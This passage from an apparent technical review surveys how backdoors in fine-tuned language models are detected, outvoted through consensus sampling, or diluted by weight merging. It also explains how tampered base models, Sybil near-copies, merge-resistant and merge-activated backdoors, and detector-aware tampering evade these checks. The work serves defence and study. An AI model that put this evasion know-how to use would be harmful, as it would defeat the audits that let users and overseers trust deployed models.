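A simpler statistic worked on a small model but not on a larger one. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognise prompts that try to hijack a language model. The tampered adapters labelled such prompts harmless if they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a citation of an internet standard. The statistic measured how unevenly each adapter's changes were spread over the model's weight matrices. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 30 tampered adapters scored higher than all four clean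 ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a randomly chosen tampered adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results differ because tampering shifted the statistic by an average of 4.2 standard deviations, measured across clean adapters, in the smaller model but by only 0.26 in the larger one. In the larger model, the random seed, which affects an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, affected the statistic more than tampering did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried on that model caught 9 of 19 tampered adapters without flagging a clean one.

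Bulut's method found none of 48 tampered adapters. One of the page's two tables was empty because these adapters did not change the layer it describes.

### Comparing a suspect with its base alone

Other methods need no reference population of fine-tunes. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared each suspect model only with its base, Qwen3.5-4B. They built five backdoors, one of them with two training methods, and made a second version of each that was meant to evade some detectors, for 12 cases in total. Their best method finds the main directions of the weight change. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words using a "lens", an estimate of how the model's later layers will transform that direction. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word related to the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brought up whales,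 ranked in the top ten.

The method produces a ranking but doesn't decide whether a model has been tampered with, so it has no false-positive rate. An auditor wouldn't know which words to look for, as the researchers did. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, but words about refusing ranked as high in its control as in the tampered model, because the method had detected a change in how the model refuses that the harmless control shared. The tampered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and a smaller share could be harder to detect.

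*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights to flag suspicious prompts instead of suspicious models. As the model runs, a monitor measures how closely its internal state aligns with each direction. The monitor records the highest and lowest values from ordinary conversations, flags any prompt that produces a value outside that range, and then widens the range to include the new value.

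The false-positive rate falls as the monitor sees more prompts. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions at the monitor's usual setting, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The actual rate was below 1% in all nine setups that Zhong and Raghunathan tested, which included 55 backdoored models. The monitor flagged at least 93% of replies to triggered prompts in eight setups and 67% in the ninth.

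These studies differ in what they treated as normal, but none relied on an honest majority among models from a hub. Khilar, Bulut and Lelle trained their own clean references, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used adapters they had built and labelled. Petrowitsch and colleagues assumed the base model was clean. Zhong and Raghunathan also took the base model as given, and they calibrated their monitor on ordinary conversations that nobody had checked for triggers.

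### Tampering in the base cancels out

Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tune's weights also removes any tampering the fine-tune inherited from the base. Suppose an attacker changes one weight in base A from 0.50 to 0.58 before its release, and an honest publisher's fine-tuning raises it to 0.60. An auditor who subtracts the released base sees only a change of 0.02, all of it made by the honest publisher.

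The same happens with every weight. Let W be the original weights, T the attacker's change and Dᵢ the change made by publisher i. Then

(W + T + Dᵢ) − (W + T) = Dᵢ

If base A contains a backdoor, all 60 of its descendants on the invented hub could inherit it and still have ordinary weight differences from the base. Subtracting one sibling from another doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the shared base weights cancel. This leaves only Dᵢ − Dⱼ, the difference between the changes fine-tuning made to each sibling.

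An auditor who has an untampered copy of the base could subtract W instead and get T + Dᵢ. This might expose fine-tunes of an altered copy of a well-known model. But the reference fine-tunes must also come from the untampered base, because if they all contain T, the auditor will treat T as normal.

The comparison could even make a fine-tune that has lost an inherited backdoor look more unusual than siblings that kept it. Fine-tuning sometimes weakens such a backdoor, and Dᵢ then includes a change that partly reverses T. This possibility follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it.

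Comparing a fine-tune's behaviour with that of its base has the same weakness, since both models react to the trigger. The studies assume this case does not arise. Lelle, for example, assumes that the attacker cannot modify the base. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method without subtracting a base, the results ranged from perfect detection to nearly random.

### When the reference population is contaminated

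Tampered models in the reference population raise its mean and standard deviation, and both effects make a tampered suspect look more normal. A short calculation, not taken from these studies, shows how large the problem is.

Suppose k of n models are tampered with in the same way, and each has a value d higher than the clean models, which are all alike. Let p = k/n be the tampered share. The mean is then pd above the clean value, and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). A tampered model is (1 − p)d above the mean, so its score is

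z = (1 − p)d / (d√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p) = √((n − k)/k)

The size of the alteration, d, cancels out, so even a very large change can't score higher than this. Ordinary variation among the clean models only lowers the score.

The auditor can leave the suspect out when calculating the mean and standard deviation. The reference population then has n − 1 models, k − 1 of them tampered with, and the score becomes √((n − k)/(k − 1)).

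| Tampered models out of ten | Score with the suspect included | Score with the suspect left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | no upper limit |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Leaving the suspect model out of the mean and standard deviation solves the problem if it is the only tampered model, but a second tampered model is enough to bring the suspect within 3 standard deviations of the mean. If six of the ten models are tampered and all ten are included in the calculation, the clean ones look more unusual, because each is 1.2 standard deviations from the mean and each tampered one is only 0.8 away.

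This method therefore fails long before honest models lose their majority. With a threshold of T, it can catch identical tampered models only if they make up less than 1/(1 + T²) of all the fine-tunes compared, which is 10% for a threshold of 3 and 20% for a threshold of 2. Base C on the invented hub has 15 fine-tunes. If an attacker used Sybil accounts to add two identical tampered ones, each would score √(15/2), or about 2.7, and a threshold of 3 would miss both.

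Tampered models distort the median less than the mean. Suppose seven clean models have the values 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and three tampered ones all have the value 20. The mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 4.7, so the tampered models are only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 11, and the median distance from it is 2. The tampered models are 9 away, or 4.5 times the median distance, so they are easy to see.

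If a fourth model with the value 20 replaces one of the clean 11s, this ratio drops to 2.8. Once six of the ten models have the value 20, the median is also 20, and only the clean models look unusual. Median-based scores thus have a breakdown point of one half, and they become less sensitive as the tampered share approaches it.

A contaminated reference probably explains the weakest result in *Watch the Weights*. The trigger words in that setup included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to calibrate the monitor. Zhong and Raghunathan believe the monitor came to treat them as normal. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

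An auditor who trains her own clean references doesn't need an honest majority among the siblings. Khilar found that five clean fine-tunes were enough, and they didn't have to be trained for the same task as the suspect. Training these references is practical for a small model but could be expensive for a large one. The auditor also still has to trust the base model.

### Triggers that nobody tries

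An auditor can compare behaviour instead of weights by sending the same prompts to a suspect and its siblings, but she may have to guess the trigger. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which can form about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and real triggers can be longer. Adding siblings doesn't make the search easier, because they all receive the same prompts.

A test phrase can sometimes expose a backdoor without matching its trigger exactly. Lelle tested adapters by adding various phrases before a prompt and checking whether the answer changed. Nearly any RFC citation activated the backdoor, with a success rate of 96%, but similar citations of other standards activated it only 17% of the time. When the test phrases included other RFC citations, the method separated tampered from clean adapters perfectly. Without them, it detected 83% to 87% of the tampered adapters with no false positives.

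An auditor can't easily predict which near misses will work. When Lelle repeated the attack on a small Llama model, the adapter learned to react to the word "per" instead of "RFC".

Some backdoors change a model's outputs even when the trigger is absent. Bulut ran the base and each suspect on six ordinary tasks with known answers and recorded which tokens were more likely under the suspect than under the base. GPT-6 Astra read a summary of these changes and flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes, six more than it had flagged from the weights. It also flagged 41 of the 48 tampered adapters. In these models, the backdoor slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even on ordinary prompts.

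### Unusual but harmless fine-tunes

A high score shows that a model is unusual, but many honest fine-tunes are unusual too. Khilar's method at first flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling all weight differences to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

The size of an adapter can cause similar errors. Lelle set a threshold using adapters of rank 16, where rank determines the number of weights. At rank 8 this threshold missed every tampered adapter, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean one. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but a fine-tune's learning rate and training data may be unknown. Siblings on a hub cover a wider range of training choices than references from a single auditor,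 but they are more likely to include tampered models.

The auditor also needs to know a fine-tune's purpose, because a model that a company trained to talk about whales would probably look much like one with a whale backdoor. To address this, the customer in Bulut's study writes a brief describing which changes the auditor should expect. When the brief described the new web address as intended, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. The closest equivalent on a hub is the model card, which the publisher writes, so a dishonest publisher could describe the suspicious change as a feature.

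Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 fine-tunes contain a backdoor like the one in Bulut's main test. At the rates in that test, the auditor would flag eight or nine of the backdoored models and about 22 clean ones, so more than 70% of the flagged models would be clean.

### Tampering designed to evade detection

Researchers have defeated weight-based and behavioural detectors with tampering designed to evade them. Khilar's method withstood several such attempts, but in two others it failed to name the trigger in any model (16 in one test and eight in the other). In the second test, the backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. Khilar concluded that a detector should rely as little as possible on the suspect model's weights when choosing which parts of the model to inspect.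 Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detectors against an attacker who knew about them.

Tampering that evades one type of detector may still be detectable by another. For an ordinary whale-related backdoor, the best weight-based method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested and a comparison of the models' outputs both ranked a whale-related word first. In two versions designed to evade weight comparisons, the weight-based method ranked such a word 101st and 261st, while the output comparison still ranked one first. In a version designed to evade output comparisons, the output comparison ranked such a word 8,582nd, while the weight-based method still ranked one first. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both methods, but they tested the evasions separately, and an attacker could try to evade both at once.

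Combining methods also helps with ordinary backdoors. In Bulut's main test, the output comparison missed one of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes and the weight comparison missed seven, but together they found all 47. In Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weight statistic caught all six tampered adapters that the behavioural test had missed. The weight statistic was unreliable on the 7-billion-parameter model, but a behavioural test that included other RFC citations flagged all six tampered adapters it was run on and did not flag the clean one.

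Flagging a model whenever either its weights or its outputs look suspicious can produce more false alarms than using one method alone. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2.2% of clean fine-tunes from their weights and 0.6% from their outputs, so the combined false alarm rate would be at most about 2.8%.

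## Does voting over several models' outputs block a hidden behaviour?

A user who can't tell which fine-tune contains a backdoor may still outvote it by acting only on answers that enough models support. She doesn't need to know the trigger or be able to recognise the harmful behaviour. For questions with a few fixed answers, a simple vote can work if most of the models are clean. Longer text needs a different rule, which has a strong guarantee but often returns no answer.

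### Votes on questions with fixed answers

Suppose five models label emails "safe" or "dangerous" by majority vote, and two of them have a backdoor that makes them label any email containing a trigger as safe. If the other three recognise a dangerous email that contains the trigger, the majority will still label it dangerous. If one of those three had the same backdoor, the majority would label it safe.

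In *The Consensus Trap*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how sudden this reversal can be by giving some of five language-model agents a private instruction favouring a particular wrong answer. This differs from a backdoor in the weights but can affect the vote in the same way. On puzzles about objects changing hands, five Llama 3.3 agents reached the right answer by majority 93.0% of the time when two had the instruction, and 0.8% of the time when three did. With Llama 4 Scout, which followed the instruction less often, accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 92.2%. The damage from a bad majority therefore also depends on how reliably the backdoor works.

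Counting the final answers differently doesn't help, for the same reason that robust aggregators fail once half their inputs are bad. A three-to-two split looks the same whether the bad models are the two or the three. Liu and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all models and all answers alike can handle both cases, even if the rule is partly random.

They did much better by having the agents take turns writing a single answer, so that clean agents could correct mistakes. With three of five Llama 3.3 agents misdirected, accuracy on the puzzles was 89.1%. But they did not test this method on models with backdoors in their weights, which may not respond to corrections.

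Even an honest majority can be wrong, because clean models often make the same mistakes, as they did in Kohli's experiment.

### Why text needs a different rule

Clean models rarely word a long answer identically, so there are usually no matching votes to count. A user could group answers by meaning, but a backdoor may lie in a detail that the grouping ignores. For example, two programs can do the same job while only one has a security hole. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that some hidden content, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking image, is provably undetectable from the output alone.

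Their method compares probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to any text, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Anyone who has downloaded several models can calculate how likely each one was to write a given answer. If a trigger made a backdoored model write that answer, the clean models will usually give the exact text a much lower probability.

The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, in which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) trained two models on separate halves of a dataset, so that a work appearing only once could influence only one of them. For each possible output, they took the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescaled the results to add up to one. If each model recites a different memorised passage half the time and the two are otherwise identical, the combined model never recites either passage.

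### How consensus sampling works

Consensus sampling, the method that Kalai and colleagues propose, has three settings: the number of models k, the number s that the user assumes are safe, and the maximum number of attempts R. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it write an answer y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with the probability given by the ratio below, and otherwise reject it.

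acceptance probability = (mean of the s lowest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities)

If all R attempts fail, the method abstains, meaning that it returns no answer.

Suppose k = 5, s = 3 and R = 1, and a triggered prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer. A backdoored model gives the unsafe answer with probability 0.9, and a clean model with probability 0.001. If two of the five models are backdoored, the randomly chosen model writes the unsafe answer about 36% of the time. The three lowest probabilities for that answer are all 0.001, so the method accepts it only 0.28% of the time. The user therefore sees it with probability 0.36 × 0.0028, or about 0.001.

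The mean of all k probabilities always cancels in this multiplication. The chance of returning an answer in one attempt is therefore simply the mean of its s lowest probabilities, which gives the following results:

| Backdoored models out of five | Unsafe answer | Safe answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
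| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The risk increases 300-fold when a third model is backdoored, but the abstention rate stays the same. The abstention rate then falls as the attacker controls more models, so a low rate is not a sign of safety.

Further attempts reduce abstention. If Z is the chance that one attempt returns an answer, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is

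(1 − Z)ᴿ

With two backdoored models, Z is about 0.40, so a single attempt ends in abstention about 60% of the time. Ten attempts reduce the abstention rate to about 0.6%, while the chance of an unsafe answer rises only from 0.1% to about 0.25%.

### Why the risk stays low

Call the total probability that a model gives to unsafe outputs its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models)

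The proof starts with a single attempt, where the chance of returning any particular output is the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models give it. This can't exceed the mean probability that the s safest models give it, because no s of the probabilities can have a lower mean than the s lowest. Summing over unsafe outputs shows that the risk of one attempt is at most the mean risk of the s safest models. With R attempts, the risk is at most R times as high.

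The user doesn't need to know which models are safe or which outputs are unsafe. But the bound is useful only if the safe models' risk is well below 1/R. In the example with two backdoored models and ten attempts, the bound is 0.01, four times the actual risk.

The proof does not require a safe majority. With s = 2, the method would keep the probability of the unsafe answer at 0.001 in a single attempt even if three of the five models were backdoored. A related rule, the pointwise median, does need a majority. It gives each output the median of its k probabilities and rescales the results. In the example, its chance of an unsafe answer rises from 0.001 with two backdoored models to 0.9 with three. Nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median, and its safety guarantee weakens when safe models have little in common.

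In consensus sampling, a safe majority matters only for whether the method answers or abstains. The chance of an answer depends on how much the safe models overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. It is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if no output is possible under all of them. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is about 35% for ten attempts and 0.5% for fifty.

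This type of bound requires s to be more than half of k. Otherwise there can be at least s bad models, and they could all give every safe answer a probability of zero. The s lowest probabilities would then be zero, and the method would reject every safe answer.

### When one act reaches several models

Kalai and colleagues note that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, which is at least three when k = 5 and s = 3. If a different developer had trained each of the five models from scratch, the attacker might need to compromise three developers.

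On a hub, tampering with one base model may be enough to defeat the method. If a user picks five of the invented hub's 100 fine-tunes at random, there is a 69% chance that at least three descend from base A. In that case, a backdoor in base A that survived fine-tuning would defeat the method with s = 3. Setting s to 1 would protect the user unless all five came from base A, which has a 7% chance, but it would also let any one model block every answer.

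An attacker could also upload near-copies of one bad model. Suppose three of the five models are such copies, and the two clean models write completely different text from them and from each other. With s = 3, the method accepts only outputs that at least three models could have written, so every answer it returns comes from the attacker's models. Like the other hub examples here, this is an inference, not a published result.

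### How much clean models overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on three image sources, all based on the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. One source secretly encoded a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at each setting of R, the number of attempts, from 1 to 4. It abstained in 37% of trials with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

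This was an easy test because the two clean sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. In theory, the abstention rate should halve with each attempt, and the results roughly fit this.

The theory also shows that the bad models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information to each answer, or about 2.3 bits with R = 4. The card number took 67 bits, so leaking all of it would require at least 29 answers. The guarantee covers only one answer at a time, so an attacker who can collect many answers may still succeed.

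Separately trained language models overlap much less over long texts than on a single token. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter models on separate parts of a web-text dataset, and their results imply a typical overlap of about 80% to 85% for each next token. If these figures simply multiplied, the overlap over 100 tokens would be less than one in ten million. The actual overlap is higher, partly because a model tends to continue in whatever style a text already has, but it still falls as an answer gets longer.

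In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried consensus sampling on groups of four fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B. Every model was trained to classify requests to a voice assistant and was also trained on medical questions, with harmful answers for some models and harmless ones for others. The harmful advice needed no trigger, so the experiment did not test backdoors.

With s = 1 and up to 20 attempts, the method returned about 90% of the classifications but only one or two of 80 medical answers. With s = 3 and one harmful sibling, it returned every classification and 78 of the 80 medical answers, and one of those 78 was harmful. The harmful sibling gave bad advice about half the time when used alone.

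The formal guarantee explains little of this success. The three harmless siblings gave bad advice in about 4% of their answers, so with 20 attempts the theorem guarantees only that the risk is at most 83%, whereas the observed rate was about 1%. Narang and colleagues did not test s = 3 with two or three harmful siblings.

The harmless siblings shared a base and training data and differed only in the random seed used for training, so their outputs overlapped enough to answer medical questions at length. However, if the base had contained a backdoor, all four models could have inherited it, and the method would have accepted the attacker's output because they agreed. Models from different bases are less likely to share tampering, but their long answers may overlap too little for the method to return anything.

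Overlap is less of a problem for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no, or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small trusted model write the answer with short hints from several larger models. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the permitted risk by the same factor, which is about a million when L = 20.

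### Agreement on each token

Narang and colleagues avoided most abstentions by combining the models' probabilities one token at a time. One of their rules, a quorum of three out of four, gives each possible next token its third-highest probability among the four models and then rescales the results. With this rule, the models answered all 80 medical questions, but harmful answers rose from 1 with one harmful sibling to 13 (16%) with two, even though two are too few to form a quorum, and to 36 with three. The proof for consensus sampling does not cover rules that rescale after every token.

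Another of their rules keeps the base model's probability for a token unless all four fine-tunes moved it in the same direction. Even when three of the four fine-tunes were harmful, this rule produced only three or four harmful answers out of 80, because the base model rarely gave harmful advice. If the base model had a backdoor, the rule would tend to preserve it, even if one or two of the fine-tunes had lost it.

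### Returning an answer every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It makes the same R attempts, but if they all fail, it chooses one of the rejected answers in what the paper calls a trace phase. It keeps up to s answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it sums the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave that answer, then returns the answer with the largest total.

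The risk is then at most

R · μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ

where μ is the mean risk of the s safest models and ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible with enough attempts. But when models barely overlap, Z is close to zero and the number of attempts needed can be impractically large. The bound is then close to ρ, which the paper does not limit.

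In the paper's experiments with a minority of unsafe models, the reliable version of consensus sampling returned far more answers from safe models than the ordinary version, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. The ordinary version abstained on 72% of requests, returned a safe model's answer on 20% and returned an unsafe model's answer on 8%. The reliable version returned a safe model's answer on 83% and an unsafe model's on 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, the ordinary version returned their answers on 16% of requests and the reliable version on 32%.

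These figures show which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was harmful. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones, and all the safe models came from the Qwen series.

The trace phase can fail even with a safe majority. Suppose k = 5, s = 3 and R = 3, and two backdoored models always give the same unsafe answer to a triggered prompt. The three clean models write long answers that hardly overlap, so the method rejects nearly everything. There is a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that a backdoored model writes at least one of the three attempts. The trace phase then returns the unsafe answer, because the two highest probabilities that models assign to it add up to 2, while those for any long clean answer are close to zero. Ordinary consensus sampling would almost always abstain.

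## Does averaging the weights of several fine-tunes remove a backdoor?

Averaging the weights of several fine-tunes often removes a backdoor that only one of them contains. It can't remove a backdoor that all the fine-tunes inherited from their base model, and attackers can design backdoors to survive it. Unlike voting, which requires running several models on every prompt, merging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models. People mostly merge models to combine their skills. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 160 merges of a single Qwen model on Hugging Face.

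### How merging works

The usual methods start from each fine-tune's weight difference, which this literature calls a task vector. Adding a task vector to the base gives it the abilities of that fine-tune. To merge several fine-tunes, a user adds up their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number λ, and adds the result to the base:

merged weights = base + λ · (sum of the weight differences)

If λ is 1/n for n models, the result is the plain average of their weights. Task arithmetic uses the same formula with a fixed λ, typically 0.3, regardless of the number of models (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024, *BadMerging*). A third method, TIES, drops small changes and resolves conflicts where fine-tunes moved the same weight in opposite directions.

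All these methods need models with the same base. Averaging combines the weights at each position in the network, so a given position has to do a similar job in every model. Networks trained separately from scratch usually store similar abilities in different places, so averaging them works badly. Fine-tunes of one base mostly keep its layout. As a result, the internal state of a merged model at each layer is close to the average of its parents' internal states, according to *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The approximation gets worse as the parents' weights move further apart.

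Users who merge weights have to choose models from one family, whereas those who vote over outputs can combine different families. On the invented hub, all the models in a merge would descend from the same base, whether A, B or C. Merging as a defence therefore depends on common descent, which also lets tampering spread from a model to its descendants.

### Different backdoors dilute each other

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose merging as a defence against backdoors. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Five of the models had backdoors, each with a different type of trigger. The researchers averaged each of these with one clean model, and also averaged all five together without a clean model. The table shows the attack success rates.

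| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

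The clean model's rates are above zero because its ordinary mistakes sometimes match the attacker's intended answer. These rates are roughly the lowest a defence could achieve.

All five models in the five-way merge were backdoored, yet merging them weakened each backdoor more than merging a backdoored model with one clean model did. An honest majority of models was therefore unnecessary. The merge weakened the backdoors because they were different, so only one model had learned to react to each trigger. Arora and colleagues also explain the result by each backdoor being in the minority. The size of the merge helped too, since a five-way average keeps a fifth of each model's changes and a two-way average keeps half.

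The method allows for other compromised models only if their backdoors are different, and the paper doesn't test a merge in which every model has the same backdoor. The closest experiment used BERT weights that the researchers had poisoned before fine-tuning. Merging neutralised that backdoor, but the models they added had different backdoors and apparently came from unpoisoned BERT.

Some clean models weakened the backdoor much more than others. When the clean model was trained on IMDb film reviews instead of SST-2, the rare-word backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time after merging. The rate was 78.0% with a model trained on Amazon product reviews, and 13.1% with three clean models trained on IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews. Training length also mattered. A backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data kept an attack success rate of 67.3% when merged with a clean model trained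 for three.

Merging also worked under conditions closer to those on a model hub. Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment models from Hugging Face, knowing little about their training, and merged a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs, which substantially reduced attack success. In a test on a language model that generates text, merging with one clean model reduced attack success from 98.5% to 2.0%. None of these backdoors was designed to survive merging.

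### Why shared tampering survives

A short calculation shows the difference between a backdoor in one fine-tune and a backdoor in the base. Let W₀ be the original weights of the base, τ the change an attacker made to them before release, and δᵢ all the changes made later in fine-tune i. The average of n fine-tunes is

(1/n) · Σ (W₀ + τ + δᵢ) = W₀ + τ + (1/n) · Σ δᵢ

If one of n fine-tunes contains a malicious change b, the average keeps only b/n. If k of them contain the same change, the average keeps kb/n. But it keeps all of τ, however many models the user adds.

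Suppose a weight in the original base is 0.50. If one of five fine-tunes raises it by 0.08 as part of a backdoor and the others leave it unchanged, the average is 0.516. If the attacker raises it by 0.08 in the base and no fine-tune changes it, the weight is 0.58 in all five models and in their average. If the attacker alters only a copy of the base, and two of the five fine-tunes descend from that copy and three from the original, the average keeps two-fifths of the alteration.

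The number of near-copies matters even more under task arithmetic, because λ doesn't shrink as the merge grows. With λ = 0.3, a single backdoored model adds 30% of its malicious change to the merge, however many clean models the user includes. Four near-copies of that model would add 120%. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies tested it.

Attack success need not fall in proportion to the backdoor's weight change. Averaging with a clean model halved the rare-word backdoor's change, but the attack still succeeded 59.3% of the time with one clean model and 99.5% with another.

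### Backdoors as directions in weight space

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolate the malicious change by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of a backdoored one trained for the same task. The result is a direction in weight space called a backdoor vector. In their image classifiers, moving a clean model along this direction sharply increased attack success and barely affected ordinary accuracy. Moving a backdoored model in the opposite direction weakened the attack.

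Adding the backdoor vector from a second attack also made the first attack more successful, especially when both aimed at the same wrong answer. This complicates the lesson from the film-review models, since backdoors planted by two independent attackers could strengthen rather than dilute each other.

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive merging. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier backdoors succeeded less than 20% of the time after a merge, because they worked only when the merge gave the tampered model a large weight. Their attack, built to work whether that weight was large or small, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker contributed one model and knew neither the other models nor the merging method.

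Pawlak and colleagues repeated this kind of attack by merging one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all trained for the same task. A simple backdoor almost disappeared, succeeding about 0.2% of the time. The merge-resistant kind succeeded 27% of the time on one dataset and 84% on another, and a strengthened version that combined several backdoor vectors reached 97% and nearly 100%. An honest majority of 90% therefore did not stop the merge-resistant attacks. The merged models' accuracy also gave no obvious sign of them, since it stayed within a tenth of a percentage point of a clean merge's.

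The resistant backdoors exploit weaknesses that the base model already had. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers can work even on a merge of only clean models. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a trigger made for one classification task worked on the clean fine-tune for that task 79% of the time, and on a merge that included the attacker's model 98% of the time. A natural weakness in the base model thus acts like τ in the calculation. These results come from image models, and language models could differ in how much of a backdoor's success depends on such weaknesses.

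### When merging makes things worse

Merging can make a task more vulnerable to a backdoor even when the model fine-tuned for that task was clean. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, averaged six image classifiers trained for different tasks. The house-number classifier was clean, and on its own it gave the attacker's answer for 36% of triggered images. On the same task, the merged model gave the attacker's answer for 73% of triggered images when two of the other five classifiers were backdoored, and for 89% when four were.

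An attacker can also publish a model whose backdoor stays dormant until someone merges the model with others from the same base. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in language models across several architectures and merging methods. The published model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, but its weights lie close to the point where it would stop refusing requests containing the trigger, and a merge can push them past that point. The attacker controls only one model and doesn't know which others a user will merge it with. Testing each model before the merge would not reveal the backdoor, so the researchers recommend auditing the merged model as well.

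### Newer defences

Several groups have tried to remove backdoors during or after a merge. Pawlak and colleagues train a simple backdoor, calculate its vector and subtract it, hoping that an unknown backdoor points in a similar direction. This lowered the 84% success rate to about 65% and the 27% rate to between 17% and 21%. It barely affected the strengthened attack on the first dataset, which still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

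Yang and colleagues search for weights that seem to be involved in a backdoor and reset them to the base model's values. With two of six models backdoored, the backdoors' average success rate on the affected tasks was 93% after plain averaging and 64% with their method. With four of six, it fell from 76% to 34%. The 76% is lower than the 93% because it averages over different tasks, so it doesn't mean that more backdoors make a merge safer. Fisher merging, an older method that gives more weight to parameters that matter more to each model, did slightly better with two backdoored models, at 60%, but its ordinary accuracy over the six tasks was about nine percentage points lower.

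The method that Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026 has much stronger results. It trains an additional model to resist the kinds of internal change that triggers cause, then merges it with the suspect merged model. In a test with two compromised models out of six, average attack success on the two targeted tasks fell from 91.90% to 5.26%. On the other four tasks, the share of predictions that the triggers changed fell from 79.95% to 7.14%. Ordinary accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. When attackers adapted to the defence in a separate test with one compromised model, their success rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.4%. The defender needs 10,000 images to train the additional model. All the models in these tests were image classifiers.

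These defences assume that the attacker contributes a fine-tune, not the base. Yang and colleagues reset suspicious weights to the base's values, which would restore τ if the attacker had tampered with the base. Zhu and colleagues start their additional model from the base and use the base as their example of clean behaviour. The subtraction method compares two fine-tunes of the same base, so τ cancels out of the vector. The method could still weaken an inherited backdoor that happened to resemble the defender's own.

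### Would a median work better than an average?

Unlike a plain average, the median, trimmed mean and Krum limit the influence of extreme inputs. For fine-tunes made for the same task, the median could remove a backdoor completely. If one of five fine-tunes raises a weight by 0.08 and the others leave it unchanged, the median change is zero.

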